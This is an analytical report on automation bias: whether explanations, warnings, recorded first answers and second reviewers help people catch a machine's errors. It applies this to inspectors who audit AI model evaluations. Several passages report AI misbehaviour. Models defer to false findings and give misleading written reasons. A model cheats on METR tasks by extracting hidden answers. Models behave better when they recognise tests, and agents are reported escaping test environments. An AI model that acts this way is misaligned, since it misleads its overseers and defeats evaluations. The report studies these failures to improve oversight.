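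This experiment is the most relevant in the section to a reviewer of written findings, although its figures on step-by-step errors come from only four cases. Its results are compatible with Fok and Weld's argument. A radiologist can check a claim about a scan against the scan itself, but doing so takes time and skill, and she may find the written reasoning plausible enough not to try.

### Why the studies disagree

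Explanations improved experts' accuracy in some experiments but not in others. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with AI, but adding explanations brought no further improvement among 116 participants. In a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), accuracy was 79.9% with AI without explanations and 82.7% with them. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better and 20 did worse.

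Reviewers can become more accurate overall while catching fewer of an AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases with two possible answers, and reviewers accept 85% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They get 76 cases right. If an explanation makes them 5 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, they get 79 right, because most of the answers are correct, but the share of wrong answers they catch falls from 40% to 35%. A study has to report results separately for correct and wrong answers to show whether explanations helped reviewers catch errors.

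Fok and Weld tried to explain the mixed results by comparing 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, people who were given explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and the explanations clearly contributed to the improvement. These were also the only tasks in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. In three other tasks, people working with the AI did better than either alone even without explanations.

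The match is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had come out. The evidence would be stronger if people who didn't know the results had classified them. Their standard for success is also stricter than catching more errors. If an AI is far more accurate than its reviewer, an explanation could help the reviewer catch more of the AI's errors and still leave the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

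Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Their review left out conference papers, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, so the agreement doesn't come from counting that experiment twice.

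Studies may disagree partly because they test different people on different tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that many studies describe their tasks poorly and don't test the people who would use the system. They report that experts rely less on explanations of individual findings because they can often judge from the raw data. Experts care more about how the system works in general. Documents called model cards supply some of this information, such as what data a system learned from and which biases its developers know about. This kind of knowledge gave the loan officer a reason to doubt the scoring system. But while some studies found that model cards reduced automation bias, others found no effect.

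Explanations can also help people who trust a machine too little. In the experiments with Israeli military personnel, features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced participants' aversion to them, and participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduces. But if less distrust only leads people to approve more strikes, they will also approve more mistaken ones.

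### Confidence scores and where to look

A confidence score can help a reviewer choose which findings to check, but she can't use it to verify a finding because it contains no evidence about the case. Scores give each finding its own *p* in the earlier condition, instead of a single *p* for all the machine's findings. For this to work, the scores must be calibrated, meaning findings with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. The AI that Bansal and colleagues used for the beer and book reviews was accurate but poorly calibrated, and they had to correct its scores before showing them to anyone.

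In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong on eight, and seven of those errors were among the 25 reviews with the lowest corrected confidence scores. A reviewer with time to check half the reviews would see four errors on average if she chose at random, and seven if she started with the lowest scores. If each check has a 70% chance of revealing an error, her catch rate would rise from 35% to 61%. She would still miss the eighth error because its score was in the top half. An institution that uses scores to decide what to check therefore also needs to check some high-confidence findings at random.

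The experiment showed less about how people use confidence scores. Everyone who had the AI's answer also had its score, so the score's effect can't be isolated. Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people an argument for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. A reviewer who doubts the AI still has to be able to work out the right answer.

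A score can also mislead a reviewer who takes it as evidence about the case. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did worse with the AI when its predictions were uncertain, and low suspicion scores seem to have reassured some of the breast-screening readers. A reviewer needs to know whether a low score means an uncertain prediction or a fairly confident prediction that nothing is wrong.

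*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which pilots benefited from seeing an aid's confidence in each case. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group stalled significantly less often and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the icing when that response wasn't working.

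The pilots' greater willingness to reverse course suggests that they corrected more mistakes. The lower number of stalls alone doesn't show that they rejected more wrong advice, since they may also have followed correct advice more readily. McGuirl and Sarter gave them a reason to doubt the aid at particular moments, and they could test that doubt by watching how the aircraft behaved.

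## Prompts to verify or disagree, second reviewers and accountability

An institution can also change what it asks of reviewers without changing the machine's output. Reminding them to check takes almost no time or money, while having them record their own answer first, or paying a second reviewer, takes much more. These measures also address different errors, so one that stops reviewers from following wrong findings may not help them catch problems the machine never flagged.

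### Reminders and warnings

Skitka tested several measures together in a second experiment for NASA. Of its 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in crews of two. The flights resembled those in her earlier experiment. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with each directive. In training, Skitka told one group that they could check directives against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they had to. A third group was also told that they had to check, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them.

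The "Verify" label had no detectable effect on either kind of error, and the training reduced only commission errors, in which crews followed a wrong directive. Crews who could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, those who had to verify followed 3.31, and those who had also learned about the two errors followed 2.59. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and no version of the training changed that significantly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the study in 2000.

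The label did nothing for omission errors because it appeared with directives, and the aid gives no directive when it misses an event. The order to verify directives also doesn't cover missed events. The third group's result is more discouraging, because these students had learned to watch the gauges even when the aid announced nothing. They may well have accepted the advice but failed to keep following it while steering.

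Skitka reports that the third group made fewer commission errors than both of the others. But with about 32 crews in each group, the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 errors is only about one and a half standard errors, so the explanation may have added little to the order. The order alone may also have helped a little, since the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of half an error. The safest conclusion is that an order to verify with an explanation works better than mere permission to verify. Even with both, crews followed 43% of the wrong directives, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them.

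Warnings worked better in three experiments that Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells predominated, a task people can do well without help. They judged 60 samples with suggestions from a fictitious AI system that made systematic errors, then 25 more without it.

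In the first experiment, some participants were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. Those told about the errors followed wrong suggestions less often than those told about the accuracy, though the two figures are equivalent. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias in AI also helped. In the third, warned participants who had the AI still made more errors than a group who worked without it from the start, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

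The two sets of results probably differ because the comparison groups knew different things. All of Skitka's students had already learned that the aid could err and that the gauges could not, so the label repeated a warning they had already received. Vicente and Matute compared their warnings with no information. If that is the reason, a first warning is worth giving, but printing it on every report probably adds little.

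The framing effect is unsettled. Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which people trusted an AI less when given any figure for its accuracy, but it made no difference whether the figure counted errors or successes. The 2026 experiments also don't show that warnings reduce omission errors, because when the AI missed a disease, it explicitly suggested that the sample was healthy, which gave participants a statement to doubt.

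The final 25 samples showed a harm that Vicente and Matute had found in 2023. People who worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistakes after they stopped using it. The warnings reduced this too. Without them, a reviewer's unaided judgement can gradually come to resemble the machine's, which makes her second look less useful than it seems.

### Recording an answer before seeing the machine's

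A stronger measure is to withhold the machine's finding until the reviewer has recorded her own, so that she can't use it in place of her own search, at least on that case. A milder version is to show the finding after a delay, which gives her time to think but doesn't require her to.

Reviewers must be required to record their own conclusion before they see the machine's. The 2004 breast-screening readers had instructions to read each film before looking at the software's marks, but nobody could tell afterwards whether they had done so or what they had concluded. A written answer would show both. It would also show whether a reviewer missed the problem or found it and then accepted the machine's answer instead. These failures look alike in a final verdict, but the reviewers need different help.

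Recording an answer first doesn't stop a reviewer from deferring to the machine. In the aircraft-identification experiment, everyone answered before seeing any advice, and members of the public still abandoned roughly a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Nobody in that experiment saw the advice first, so it can't show how much recording an answer first helped.

The institution may therefore gain more from the record than the reviewer does. Suppose a machine is wrong on 50 of 1,000 findings, each with two possible answers. A reviewer who hasn't seen the findings is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the machine's. The two will disagree on about 230 cases:

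50 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.2 = 40 + 190 = 230.

Those 230 cases contain 40 of the machine's 50 errors, and the institution can send all 230 to someone else without asking the first reviewer to change her mind. If she saw the machine's findings first and dropped half her correct objections as a result, only 20 of the errors would show up as disagreements.

This calculation holds only if her errors are independent of the machine's. If the same cases are hard for both, or she has picked up the machine's biases as Vicente and Matute describe, more of its errors will be in cases where the two agree.

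The other drawback is time. At four hours a case, reading 1,000 cases without the machine takes about two working years, which removes much of the reason for buying it. An institution could instead require a first answer on a random fifth of the cases. It would then learn how often its reviewers abandon correct judgements, but the other cases would get no protection. Reviewers may also resent repeating work that the machine usually does well, and someone in a hurry can type a guess just to see the finding.

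### Hearing the other side

Reviewers who agree too readily might do better if someone argued against the machine's findings. An institution could appoint a colleague to object to each finding, or have a language model write the case for the opposite conclusion. Either would give the reviewer a reason to look at evidence she would otherwise skip.

If a dissenter has to object to everything, the reviewer learns nothing from her objections. Suppose 5% of findings are wrong, and a dissenter objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 80% of the correct ones. Her objection raises the chance of an error only to about 5.6%. Suppose a second dissenter objects only when she has found something, and does so for 60% of wrong findings and 5% of correct ones. Her objection raises the chance to about 39%. The second dissenter misses more errors but is far more useful, because the reviewer can take each of her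 objections seriously.

An assigned objection can still help if it points the reviewer to a passage or scan that contradicts the finding, because she can check that evidence herself. If it only offers a plausible argument, she has to weigh one argument against another, which may be as hard as the original question. This may be why the machine-written counter-arguments in a study by Bansal and colleagues made people agree with an uncertain AI less often but did not make them significantly more accurate.

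Counter-arguments could also do harm where the machine is usually right. If 50 of 1,000 findings are wrong, and counter-arguments make a reviewer 5 percentage points more likely to reject any finding, she will on average catch 2.5 more wrong findings but also reject 47.5 more correct ones. A trial of counter-arguments therefore has to count both, because a rise in objections alone doesn't show that they work.

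### A second person on the same screen

A second reviewer ought to catch some of the errors that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 40% of the machine's errors, two who work independently will both miss only 16%. But if the second accepts the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half, both will miss 28%.

In the crew experiment, a second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the display and had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

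The experiment was large enough to rule out the possibility that the two crew members acted as independent observers. Given the overall average of 1.85 missed events, independence would have meant about 2.6 misses for students working alone and 1.1 for crews, a gap of around four standard errors. The experiment might not have detected a smaller benefit. The two crew members used the same display and the same aid, so both had the same reason to relax, and the co-pilot also had the multiplication to do.

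Each person may also have relied on the other. Skitka cites research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. If an institution makes two people jointly responsible for a finding, each may therefore check it less carefully than they would alone.

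In a companion study at NASA Ames, two-person crews of professional pilots also made these errors, so a trained colleague doesn't eliminate automation bias. Because the study had no lone pilots for comparison, it doesn't show whether a colleague reduces the bias.

These results are evidence against having two people review the same output at the same time. They are less relevant to a second reviewer who works separately, doesn't know the first reviewer's verdict and has no other task. That arrangement comes closer to the independence that the arithmetic requires, and it takes a full second reading.

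### An AI system as the second reviewer

An AI system could do the second reading more cheaply, but it too can defer to a false finding. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested this with four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 20 radiology images from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding. In one condition, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to use. In another, it came in a sentence that attributed it to a radiologist.

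The table covers only the cases that each model first answered correctly.

| Model | Cases | Gave up the correct answer after a false tool result | Gave it up after a false claim from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

Opus 5, the highest of the four models in Anthropic's range, abandoned 1 of its 13 correct answers after the false tool result and 10 of the same 13 after the claim attributed to a radiologist. All the models had committed to an answer beforehand, so recording a first answer was not enough to prevent such changes in models either.

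The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "radiologist", because the tool's finding came as structured data in reply to a request, while the other claim came unrequested in ordinary prose. The models may defer to medical authority, or to anything that looks like a statement from the user. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

A low figure for the tool doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement either. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it seems to have largely ignored the tool. Sonnet 5 didn't use the tool in 7 of its 15 cases. In the 8 cases where it received the false result, it gave up 3 correct answers (37.5%).

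An instruction to verify automated findings against the image reduced the error rate from 83% to 50% for Haiku 4.5, from 43% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20% to zero for Sonnet 5. None of these reductions was statistically significant after Roy and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. They tested the instruction only with the tool's findings, so it's unclear whether it would help against a false claim from a person.

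A supervisor could not have relied on the models' written reasons to learn what had happened. When they gave up a correct answer, the models almost never mentioned a conflict with the finding and usually cited the image as their basis. Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of a patient's diaphragm kept their normal domed shape. After the false claim, it wrote that the same image showed the dome was gone. A language model sorted these reasons for the study without a human check, so the exact rates are doubtful. But the diaphragm example shows how easily a model can produce detailed evidence for either side, which is a warning to anyone who wants to use one as an assigned dissenter.

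In this pilot study, Roy and colleagues planned to use 251 cases but stopped at 20, and they supplied the false findings themselves rather than taking them from a real tool's mistakes. The percentages are rough, though for each of the two strongest models the difference between the two conditions is too large to be chance. An institution that uses an AI system as a second reviewer should give it the evidence without the first reviewer's verdict. If the system must see both, the institution should keep the system's first answer as well as its last, because the last may not show that the answer changed.

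### What the reviewer has to answer for

Accountability changes the reviewer's motives. If she must answer for her mistakes, she bears part of the loss that would otherwise fall on other people.

In an experiment with 181 participants that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors with an automated aid, but those held accountable for their speed did not. An institution that says it wants accuracy but judges its reviewers by the number of reports they finish is in effect holding them accountable for speed.

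A smaller experiment points the same way. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. People with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the researchers found no such difference among those they held accountable. Each of the four groups had only around 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

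In Mosier and colleagues' glass-cockpit experiment with the false engine fire, however, imposing accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots' performance. Pilots may already feel answerable for the safety of a flight, so a researcher's instructions may add little. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, in which case telling a less conscientious colleague that she is accountable might not change her behavior.

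Accountability can also push a reviewer towards the machine. Let *q* be the probability, in her judgement, that a finding is wrong. Let *A* be the blame she expects if she signs a wrong finding, and *B* the blame if she rejects a correct one. If she wants only to avoid blame, she rejects the finding when *q* × *A* > (1 − *q*) × *B*, or

*q* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If a reviewer would be blamed equally for a mistaken rejection and a mistaken signature, she rejects any finding that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken rejection would bring four times as much blame, she signs unless she is at least 80% sure of an error. This could describe the radiologists who felt legally obliged to follow up an AI's marks that they doubted. If a mistaken signature would bring nine times as much blame, she rejects once the probability of an error passes 10%. A reviewer who has found an oddity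 and puts the chance of an error at 34% would sign in the first two cases and reject in the third.

*A* depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. A mistaken rejection may be discovered within weeks, when the other party complains, while a wrong finding that everyone accepted can stay hidden for years. If the official penalty for a wrong signature is nine times the penalty for a mistaken rejection, but only one wrong signature in ten is ever discovered, the expected penalty for a wrong signature is slightly lighter than the penalty for a mistaken rejection, and her threshold rises from 10% to about 53%. Seeded errors help because the institution already knows the right answer and can respond at once.

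It would also be fairer to hold a reviewer accountable for reading the evidence than for being right, which is close to the standard Jovchevski and colleagues use for negligence. This approach doesn't punish her for missing a problem that a careful reader would also have missed, but it is fair only if the institution gives her time to read the evidence.

### Which cases people should see

With all of these measures, a person reviews every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ask in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* which cases a person should review at all. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

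Their method applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. Suppose an AI gives a probability *x* that it is, and that the probabilities are calibrated. Someone who simply follows the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person is right after she sees the AI's figure and does her own research. To get the most correct answers, the institution should let the AI decide whenever

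*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*),

and should give the case to a person otherwise.

This rule is appealing because the institution can apply it knowing only how often reviewers are right at each level of *x* and how often each level occurs. It doesn't need to know why they go wrong. The rule assumes that accuracy depends only on the stated probability, not on how the AI words it or which other cases the reviewer receives. This is only approximately true, so the researchers tested the rule's predictions in a second experiment.

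First, 1,501 members of the US public each judged 30 statements, with probabilities from GPT-4o. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right about 62% of the time, so their own research helped. But when the AI's figure was below about 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. They also put less effort into those cases, spending about 40% less time when the AI's figure was 100% than when it was 50%.

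A second group of about 2,000 people then worked under several arrangements. The figure for the AI alone is the accuracy a person would get by following it every time.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI on confident cases, people without it on the rest | 74.7% |
| The AI on confident cases, people with it on the rest | 74.9% |

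Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than having people judge all of them with the AI's help. Once the cases with high AI confidence were left to the AI, showing people its probability on the rest made no significant difference to accuracy. An institution could therefore withhold the AI's output on those remaining cases, so that reviewers could not defer to it, with little loss of accuracy.

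The division also cut people's average time per statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting the automated statements as zero. Participants couldn't spend the saved time on the harder statements, but professional reviewers might be able to. Errors would also make up a larger share of what reviewers see, because an AI's mistakes tend to be among its least confident answers, as they were in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Seeing errors more often might help reviewers catch a larger share of them.

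Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the under-response to overconfidence. Statements that people reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that people gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to their own research. This differs from the chest X-ray study's explanation. The researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance, and it depends on further assumptions about how people form their judgements. If the analysis is right, telling reviewers how accurate the machine is will help less than showing them how often they are wrong.

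The rule counts every error equally, which is the main weakness of the result for high-stakes review. Suppose the machine passes a case as safe but gives it a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a reviewer looking at such cases would catch 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 20% of the safe ones. Sending her the case reduces the expected harm if missing a danger is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the machine puts the chance of danger at 1%, the ratio has to exceed about 28. The method can weight errors differently, but someone has to choose the weights, and a person should see more of the cases the machine is confident about when a missed danger matters more.

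A better model also changes the best division of work between people and AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate is based on the earlier participants' behaviour and covers only checking factual statements against established answers.

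Any such arrangement depends on the machine's probabilities staying calibrated, so the institution has to check a random sample of the cases that the machine decided alone. The sample can't be small, because even if the machine was right in all 300 cases checked, it could still be wrong in about 1 in 100 overall.

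## What this predicts for inspectors checking automated evaluations of AI models

At the start of December 2026, no international inspectorate existed to check AI models that states or companies had declared. But in September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that more than 30 countries backed a declaration urging states to explore whether AI needs a new institution. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains that shortly before a UN meeting on 15 December, it was still unsettled who would have the power to enforce international rules.

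The nearest body with legal powers is the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early November it was still analysing the replies and had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had learned of some of these cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

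The Office has also hired a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop cyber evaluations and carry out technical assessments on request, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. National bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models too, but each answers to its own government. Any prediction about international inspectors therefore has to rely on evidence about people in other jobs.

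### One result, from task to verdict

Suppose an agreement treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The declared model solves 370, or 74%, so the automated report clears it. The threshold and the model are invented, but one of the problems the model fails is a real example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

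The task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that it can read "type hints", the labels programmers use to mark what kind of data a value holds. The inspector's report names the benchmark and may include a sample problem. If the evaluator keeps the problems private so that developers can't train on them, the inspector has to ask for access to the others.

Software then gives the model the problem description and the project's code from before the original programmers fixed the problem. The model works on a solution, and the software saves a transcript. In one mathematics evaluation by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, a single attempt can take up to 72 hours of working time. An inspector who reads only the report does not see any of this process.

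The grader comes next. In some evaluations it is a second AI model, but here it is a set of tests hidden from the declared model, whose solution must pass all of them. The tests for this problem import a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description doesn't mention. If a model writes a correct solution that uses another name, the tests stop with an error before they check whether it works. The inspector sees a "fail". If she opens the transcript, she finds sensible code, and she can discover the fault only by comparing the tests with the description.

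The software turns the passes and failures into a percentage score. Its rules for doubtful cases affect that score, but the score doesn't show them. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model gets no points if it submits a wrong answer or uses up its text allowance before submitting one (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). A zero can therefore mean that the model couldn't solve the problem or that it hadn't finished.

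The last step compares the score with the threshold. The inspector sees one sentence, which says that the model is below it.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of those, or about 82. If all 82 are among the declared model's 130 failures, it solved 370 of the remaining 418 problems, or 88.5%. That is well above the threshold, so the report that cleared the model would be wrong.

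### Faults that evaluators have found

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad problems from an older set. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose the 500. For the later audit, OpenAI took the problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

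Overstrict tests make a model look less capable than it is, but the same audit also found memorised answers, which have the opposite effect. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, over 15 turns for each problem, to see whether they could give details they should not have had access to. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems, so these had been in their training data.

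OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers found 249. The engineers had to judge each task themselves before seeing the machine's analysis. They reported tests that accept incomplete solutions in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

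But neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both missed any faults there. This is how omission errors arise. An independent audit of the whole set found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and its author told the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*). Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

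FrontierMath had a larger share of faulty problems, far above its makers' first estimate of 7% (Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). In June, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

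Every model scored higher on the corrected version of the benchmark, and the ranking stayed similar (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Someone comparing models would therefore have reached similar conclusions with the old version. But an inspector comparing one model's score with a fixed danger threshold would have underestimated the danger, because the old scores were too low.

Sometimes the tasks are sound but what the model did is hard to score. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on over 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate (Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the method plainly). METR caught Sol cheating more often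 than any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

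METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. It still concluded that the model falls short of OpenAI's highest risk threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An inspector checking that conclusion would gain little from rereading METR's transcripts. She would need to check the other scores from OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

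The hardest fault for inspectors to find is a model behaving better because it recognises a test, since every transcript can still be accurate and every grade correct. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from covertly pursuing their own goals. According to OpenAI, covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests. But Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that the models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers saw this in the models' written reasoning and showed that it was a cause of the better behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that, for the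 same reason, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

People found most of these faults because they wanted to know whether the model or the test was to blame for a failure. OpenAI, for example, audited the problems that its model kept failing. A developer under inspection has the opposite motive, since a low score clears its model and it gains nothing by showing that the tests were too strict. The inspecting body would therefore have to look for such faults itself.

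### What the earlier evidence predicts

Nobody has run these experiments on inspectors of AI models. Some of the predictions are supported by tests on similar tasks, in which people reviewed a machine's findings and had comparable reasons to make mistakes. Others are inferred from less similar work, and a few are conjecture.

The best supported prediction is that inspectors will miss more wrong all-clears than false alarms. Sandia researchers tested this on similar tasks in safeguards research. Gastelum and colleagues report that part of the difference existed without a machine, as people working alone correctly judged 90% of the images with no target and 72% of those with one. The small group of nuclear experts also handled the model's false positives better than its false negatives.

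The gap could be wider for AI evaluations. Suppose an evaluation has 200 runs, the model succeeds in ten, and each transcript takes half an hour to check. An inspector who doubts an alarm has to spend five hours reading the ten successes, while one who doubts an all-clear has to spend 95 hours reading the 190 failures. A few real successes establish that a model can do something, but failures show only that it didn't do it under those conditions. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards department has said it has zero tolerance for false negatives from some machine-learning tools. Human review can't meet that standard for evaluations of AI models.

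A second prediction, that catch rates will fall as the evaluator's record improves, is an inference from experiments on online workers who saw over a hundred images in a session. An inspector might review 40 reports a year, two of them wrong, and never learn which two. She would then base her trust more on the evaluator's reputation than on her own experience. That reputation may be better than the evaluator deserves, because undiscovered errors don't count against it. The FrontierMath benchmark, for example, had a much better reputation than it deserved while people believed that 7% of its problems were wrong.

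Another inference from the maze and radiology studies is that a fluent rationale will help inspectors only if it makes checking easier. An inspector can check "The model obtained the administrator's password in run 31" by reading one passage, which takes a minute, but "The model shows only a superficial grasp of intrusion techniques" doesn't direct her to any passage. All-clears are especially prone to this problem, because no single passage shows that a model can't do something. A more useful rationale for an all-clear would list the failed runs that came closest to success and where each went wrong. The inspector could then see whether the model or the test was at fault.

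Printing "verify before signing" on each report will probably do little. That inference comes mainly from one experiment with students, in which such a label had no detectable effect. A specific warning may help more, such as "this benchmark's tests have rejected correct solutions before," because the inspector then knows what to look for.

A second inspector who reads the same report will probably add less than the body hopes. This inference rests mainly on the experiment with student crews. The history of SWE-bench Verified is also consistent with it, since three experts checked every problem independently and at least 82 faulty ones still got through. That history is an imperfect test because the experts may have removed hundreds of other faulty problems, and some faults probably became visible only when a strong model's correct solutions kept failing. But reviewers can evidently miss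 the same faults even when they work independently.

### A worked example with borrowed numbers

Suppose 100 reports clear a model and five of them are wrong. The table's catch rates come from the 2004 breast-screening study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which readers caught 46% of the cancers the software had failed to mark when they worked without it and 21% when they worked with it. An "aided" inspector reads the report before the transcripts, and an "unaided" one judges the transcripts without seeing the report.

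| Who reviews the 100 reports | Wrong all-clears that get through |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 |
| One aided inspector | 3.95 |
| Two aided inspectors who miss the same ones | 3.95 |
| Two aided inspectors who err independently | 3.1 |
| One unaided inspector | 2.7 |
| One aided and one unaided, who err independently | 2.1 |

One inspector working without the automated report does better here than two who have it, even if those two make independent errors. If the body can afford a second inspector, it gains more by withholding the report from her than by giving it to both.

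An unaided inspector also challenges more correct reports. In the same study, readers using the software wrongly recalled 6% of the healthy women whose films had no marks, compared with 12% when they read without it. Applying those rates to the 95 correct reports gives 5.7 mistaken challenges with the report and 11.4 without it. Working unaided prevents 1.25 wrong all-clears but adds 5.7 mistaken challenges, so it reduces total harm if a wrong all-clear is more than about 4.6 times as harmful as a mistaken challenge. That seems likely where the model is dangerous and a challenge leads only to a second test, but it is less clear if a challenge leads straight to a public accusation.

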